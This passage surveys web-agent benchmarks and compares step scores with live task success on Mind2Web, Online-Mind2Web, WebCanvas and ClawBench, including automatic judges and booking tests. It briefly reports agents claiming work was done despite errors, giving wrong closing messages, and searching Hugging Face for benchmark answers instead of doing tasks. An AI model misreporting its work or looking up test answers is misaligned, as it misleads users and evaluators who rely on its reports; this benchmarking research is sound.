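| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.0% | 77.0% | 53.9% |
| Fara 7B | 52.2% | 59.6% | 31.1% |
| GUI-Owl 8B | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.7% |
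| UI-TARS 7B | 51.1% | 17.4% | 8.9% |

The three small agents found the right listing about equally often, but GUI-Owl and UI-TARS then failed at least three times out of four. To book a listing, an agent must enter the dates and the number of guests, so trouble with calendars would fit this pattern, but Chung and colleagues don't report which part of the booking failed. Their sites contain no built-in drop-down menus, so the results don't cover the SELECT operation.

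Fara's developers trained it to stop before entering personal or payment details. When asked to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool, it found the right one, went to the last page and stopped without clicking "Confirm and pay". A strict check of the final state would count this as a failure, so Chung and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent has reached the right item and gathered enough information to act, even without the final click.

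## Whether step scores predict completed tasks on live websites

Step scores are fairly good at ranking similar agents by how many live tasks they complete, but they have repeatedly misranked agents of different kinds. Models trained on recorded demonstrations tend to complete fewer live tasks than their step scores suggest, and large general-purpose models tend to complete more.

### What changes on a working website

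In live evaluation, an agent has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, but it can also correct them. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator, asked for black men's blazers in size M on Uniqlo's website, chose blue by mistake, noticed the error and changed the colour to black. In snapshot evaluation, choosing blue would have failed the whole task. *UItron* (2025) also cites this chance to recover as a reason why live and snapshot results differ.

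Any route that reaches the goal also counts on a live website, so *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats snapshot task success as a lower bound on an agent's true success rate. This is reasonable if the website hasn't changed, since an agent that chooses every recorded action should also finish the task live. The bound is less reliable if the site has been redesigned or shows the pop-ups and CAPTCHAs that Mind2Web's recordings leave out.

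### SeeAct on saved and live pages

Zheng and colleagues tested the same four agents both ways on 90 tasks from Mind2Web's test splits. For the live runs, they updated past dates in tasks such as flight searches and replaced tasks that no longer worked. They used only tasks that didn't require logging in. A person watched each run, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

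The step scores in the table are averages over the three splits. The scores for Flan-T5 XL and SeeAct with the textual list come from the full splits, and those for the other two agents come from samples of 30 tasks per split.

| Agent | Step success | Snapshot tasks, no errors | Snapshot tasks, at most one error | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 44.5% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
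| GPT-4, text only | 29.7% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, textual list | 36.5% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, people locating the elements | 63.0% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Flan-T5 XL beat SeeAct with the textual list on all three snapshot measures, but it completed only 8 live tasks, while SeeAct completed 34. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 completed 12 live tasks, and its lead over Flan-T5 XL could easily be due to chance.

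SeeAct's live success rate was more than eleven times its strict snapshot rate, so it must often have taken a different route or recovered from a mistake. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V identified a wrongly formatted mobile number and described how to fix it. Flan-T5 XL was trained on cleaned-up demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, and this probably explains part of its poor live result.

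All four agents completed fewer tasks as the number of recorded actions rose. The gap between SeeAct with the list and SeeAct with human help also widened on longer tasks, because errors in locating elements carry over into later steps.

### Points that every route must pass

Having a person watch every run is slow. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong et al., 2024) automated the check by marking "key nodes", the points that every route to a goal has to pass through. One of its tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes. An agent may start from the homepage or a search engine, and it may sort the films before or after filtering them. But it has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort the list, so the task has three key nodes.

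A program checks the key nodes while the agent works. It uses the page's address where possible, because the address is less likely to change in a redesign than an element's position in the HTML. The program requires an exact match, looks for a piece of text or has a language model compare meanings, depending on the node. The agent completes the task if it passes every node, and its completion rate is the share of nodes it passes.

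Pan and colleagues used this method to build Mind2Web-Live, a set of 542 Mind2Web tasks averaging 4.5 key nodes each. They left out all tasks that mention specific dates or times, which must have removed most flight, hotel and car-rental bookings. On the remaining tasks, agents did better with entertainment than with shopping or travel. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 23.1% of the 104 test tasks and passed 48.8% of their key nodes.

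Passing the last key node was enough to confirm that the agent had completed the task for only 46 of the 104 test tasks, so the intermediate checks matter. On a rental site, for example, a page of available cars may not show whether the agent has applied every filter the user asked for.

Pan and colleagues also ran three models on the same 40 tasks in both kinds of test.

| Model | Snapshot step success | Snapshot task success | Live completion rate | Live task success |
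|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, fine-tuned | 44.3% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 5.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 10.0% |

The live task success rates differ by only one task, which is too little to rank the models. The completion rates are better evidence, and MindAct had the lowest, although its step score was by far the highest. Its training data was about a year old at the time of the live test, so some sites had changed since people recorded it. The models may also have run in different agent programs in the live test, which would make their results less comparable.

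### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded actions. Pan and colleagues had earlier found that 12% of their 780 tasks had expired. The later figure is higher partly because more time had passed and partly because it includes tasks that can still be completed by a different route. Pan and colleagues had also already removed tasks with dates, which expire soonest.

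The new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of the tasks, 167 come from Mind2Web unchanged, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from Mind2Web-Live and 75 are new. Xue and colleagues left out ambiguous tasks and websites with strong bot protection.

Researchers built Online-Mind2Web because they distrusted the near-90% scores that agent developers had reported on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark with 15 websites. To test how easy WebVoyager was, they wrote a simple agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results. It completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main tests, every agent started on the relevant website with instructions not to use Google.

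At least two people graded each of the 1,800 runs, and a third resolved disagreements. The table also shows scores from WebJudge, an automatic judge that Xue and colleagues tested with two language models.

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
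| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

With 300 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about five points, so the last four agents are effectively tied. SeeAct, an agent from early 2024 that chooses from a list of elements, did as well as three newer agents. Choosing from a list did not clearly handicap agents of that strength on live websites in 2025.

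The two leading agents could also take more steps. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E were limited to 25 steps, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 could take 50 and Operator often produced over 100 screenshots. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and it spent up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks. The extra steps may explain some of its lead. But on tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, where a limit of 25 is generous, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% and Operator 83.1%. The average success rate across all six agents fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard ones.

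Filtering and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation for 19.6%. One failed task was to find United or American Airlines flights from London to New York arriving between 8 pm and 11 pm. Operator found the right control, a time slider, but didn't set it correctly. In another task, it searched for used cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user had asked for 2004 to 2012.

### How the automatic judge works

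WebJudge first lists the requirements in the task description, such as a location and a minimum rating. It then describes every screenshot from the run, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, a language model receives the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

Xue and colleagues left the agent's closing message out of this process because such messages are often wrong. For example, when asked for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California. An evaluation method that relied on the closing message could easily count failed tasks as completed.

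The judge's instructions are strict about filters. If the user wants a price between $25 and $200, an agent that sets the filter from $0 to $200 fails the task. But a run can succeed with no search results if the agent did everything correctly. This is sensible when a flight has sold out.

With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human graders on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This gap is smaller than the 14.3% disagreement rate because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, but how much they cancel varies by agent. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, WebJudge disagreed with the graders on 17.7% of runs and gave a success rate 9 points too low. If the human verdicts are correct, it wrongly failed about 13% of all runs and wrongly passed about 4%. Small gaps between agents in later papers that rely on WebJudge are therefore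 weak evidence that one agent is better.

### SeeAct and Browser Use with newer models

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) ran SeeAct and Browser Use on Online-Mind2Web with several newer models and recorded the cost. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of completed tasks, assuming each agent attempted all 300 tasks.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
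|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | $1.35 |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | $13.14 |
| SeeAct with Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | $2.24 |

When both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Browser Use completed ten more of the 300 tasks than SeeAct, at more than six times the cost. The ten-task difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't clearly show that Browser Use is more capable.

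A success rate can also hide harmful mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues examined the logs of agents on several other benchmarks and found cases in which an agent had booked a flight with the wrong credit card. Someone who only checked whether a booking existed could miss this.

### How well step scores rank agents

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report both scores for the largest set of systems. They trained four models, also called GUI-Libra, on recorded web and phone tasks, including Mind2Web's training set. They tested these and other systems on a revised version of the Mind2Web snapshots, with the action history rewritten in ordinary language, and on Online-Mind2Web with a limit of 30 steps. The live score is the average of two automatic judges' scores.

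| System | Average step success | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra 8B | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| GUI-Libra 4B | 50.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 29.7% |
| GUI-Libra 7B | 46.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43.8% | 19.3% |
| GUI-Libra 3B | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 29.7% |
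| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 23.4% | 4.8% |

Across all 13 systems, the correlation between the two scores is 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Without the weakest model, it falls to 0.43. The correlation is higher among the ten models that act without a separate model to locate elements, at 0.88, or 0.70 without the weakest.

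The three GPT systems did better live than expected from their step scores. GPT-4.1 with UGround scored almost ten points lower than GUI-Libra 4B on steps but completed slightly more live tasks. Zheng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues similarly found that models trained on Mind2Web did relatively well on saved pages, while general-purpose models did relatively well live. There are exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-VL 32B, which scored 12 points higher than the 7B version on steps but completed fewer live tasks.

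Step scores are more useful for measuring the effect of a change to one model. Yang and colleagues built each GUI-Libra model from one of the Qwen models in the table, and training raised both scores in all four cases. For the 3B model, step success rose by 19.3 points and live success by 16.5. For the 8B model, the gains were 6.7 and 8.7 points. Step success and WebArena task success also both rose when Gan and colleagues added decision heads to their smaller model.

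Yang and colleagues also derive a mathematical condition under which step scores say something about live success:

live success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action on the recorded pages, which is close to the step score. η is the probability that it chooses some other valid action on those pages, so 1 − M − η is the probability that it chooses an invalid one. C, which is at least 1, measures how much more often the agent encounters some pages than they appear in the recordings.

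Suppose a rental takes seven steps and C is 1. An agent with M = 0.60 and η = 0.25 makes a real mistake on 15% of steps, and the bound is

1 − 7 × 0.15 = −0.05

which guarantees nothing. An agent with M = 0.50 and η = 0.45 makes a real mistake on only 5% of steps, and the bound is

1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65

so it will complete at least 65% of such rentals, despite its lower step score. This is how a step score can reverse the order of a model that copies demonstrators closely and one that often finds its own way.

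The bound is more useful for explaining reversals than for predicting scores. It applies only if the agent stays on pages that the recordings cover, and it doesn't account for recovery from mistakes. Real values of C are probably well above 1, which would weaken the guarantee further. Calculating η also requires knowing which unrecorded actions are valid.

### Office work and everyday transactions in 2026

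By late 2026, agents had become very good at some kinds of browser work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, although they received only screenshots and could act only by clicking and typing. Several of the models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. According to Artificial Analysis, frontier models also score close to the maximum on other public browser benchmarks.

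Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. On a travel site, the user of such an agent might learn of a misread date only from the confirmation.

Scores were much lower in a test of everyday errands earlier in the year. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as buying a product, reserving a service or applying for a job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most, 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not completed by any model.

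The difference between the two results has several likely causes.

| | Artificial Analysis | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Edit a document | Submit an order, booking, application or other form |
| Website | Office for the web, with files ready in a folder | 144 public sites, many with logins or bot detection |
| Time limit | 2 hours for a main task | 30 minutes |
| Grading | A program checks the saved file and gives partial credit | A language model passes or fails the whole run |
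| Strongest models | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The age of the models may matter as much as any other factor. ClawBench's eight models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and they include none of the three that scored 98% on office work. The 33.3% is therefore a poor estimate of what the best agents could do on such websites in December 2026.

But differences between the websites must account for much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both completed nearly nine in ten tasks on WebSTEP's purpose-built accommodation site, but Claude completed only three of ClawBench's 13 travel tasks and GPT-5.4 only one. Neither the different agent programs nor the small sample easily explains a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

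Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the best travel score in ClawBench, each completing four of 13 tasks (30.8%). The eight models together succeeded in 15 of 104 travel runs, or about 14%, compared with 18% of all runs. Travel scores differ slightly in a more detailed table in the same paper, which lists two completed tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of three.

### Testing a booking without making one

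Mind2Web's demonstrators avoided real bookings by marking the last click as fake. ClawBench lets the agent make that click, but blocks the message that the browser would send to the website to make the task final. Before the test, a person completes each task and identifies this message. During the agent's run, a program saves the message's contents and blocks it. The website behaves normally until then, and the saved message shows which dates, names and items the agent would have submitted. The program blocked the right message in all 153 human test runs.

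This method lets researchers study the last step of a booking, where many runs ended. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures by hand. In seven, the agent got through most of the task but stopped before submitting. In eight, it ran into anti-bot defences, and in five it got stuck at a login or sign-up page. One run on Airbnb went through 1,204 actions before time ran out.

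GPT-5.4 often stopped early, and half its runs used no more than four browser actions. Its 6.5% score therefore probably reflects declining tasks or having trouble getting started more than an inability to find the right buttons.

An agent can pass a ClawBench task without submitting the form if something blocks it at an accepted stopping point after it has done everything required. The eight models passed 215 of 1,224 runs, but the program intercepted a final message in only 111, so at least 104 of the passes must be of this kind.

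### Weaknesses of live tests

Bot detection affects scores on live websites but has little to do with how well an agent chooses elements. ClawBench's agents repeatedly ran into it on several sites, including the car-rental site Sixt. Online-Mind2Web leaves out websites with strong bot protection, so it tests navigation better but is less useful for predicting whether an agent could rent a car for someone. Scores from the two benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable.

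A judge can be less reliable than its agreement rate suggests. In ClawBench, the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 85% of GPT-5.4's 153 runs. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same run. They agreed only on failures, and a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer more often. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge and reviewer agreed on 47 passes, so that model's score is much more trustworthy.

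Two versions of one judge can also give very different scores. In Xue and colleagues' tests, WebJudge with o4-mini and a version that uses a small trained model to select screenshots never differed by more than two points. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, the two versions gave Qwen3-VL 32B success rates of 19.3% and 34.3%, and ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 in opposite orders. The live column in the table of 13 systems averages these differing scores, so the weak correlation with step scores is partly due to noise in the live scores.

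Differences in test procedure also make scores hard to compare. GPT-5 completed 42.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks as part of SeeAct and about 30% when paired with UGround. Snapshot scores vary too. Gan and colleagues list Aguvis 7B at 60.4% on new tasks, while Yang and colleagues measured 37.7% on their revised version of the data. Mismatched procedures could therefore produce a low correlation between published step scores and live scores, even if the two abilities were closely related.

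Finally, an agent on the open web can look up a benchmark's answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. Snapshot evaluation prevents such searches during the test.
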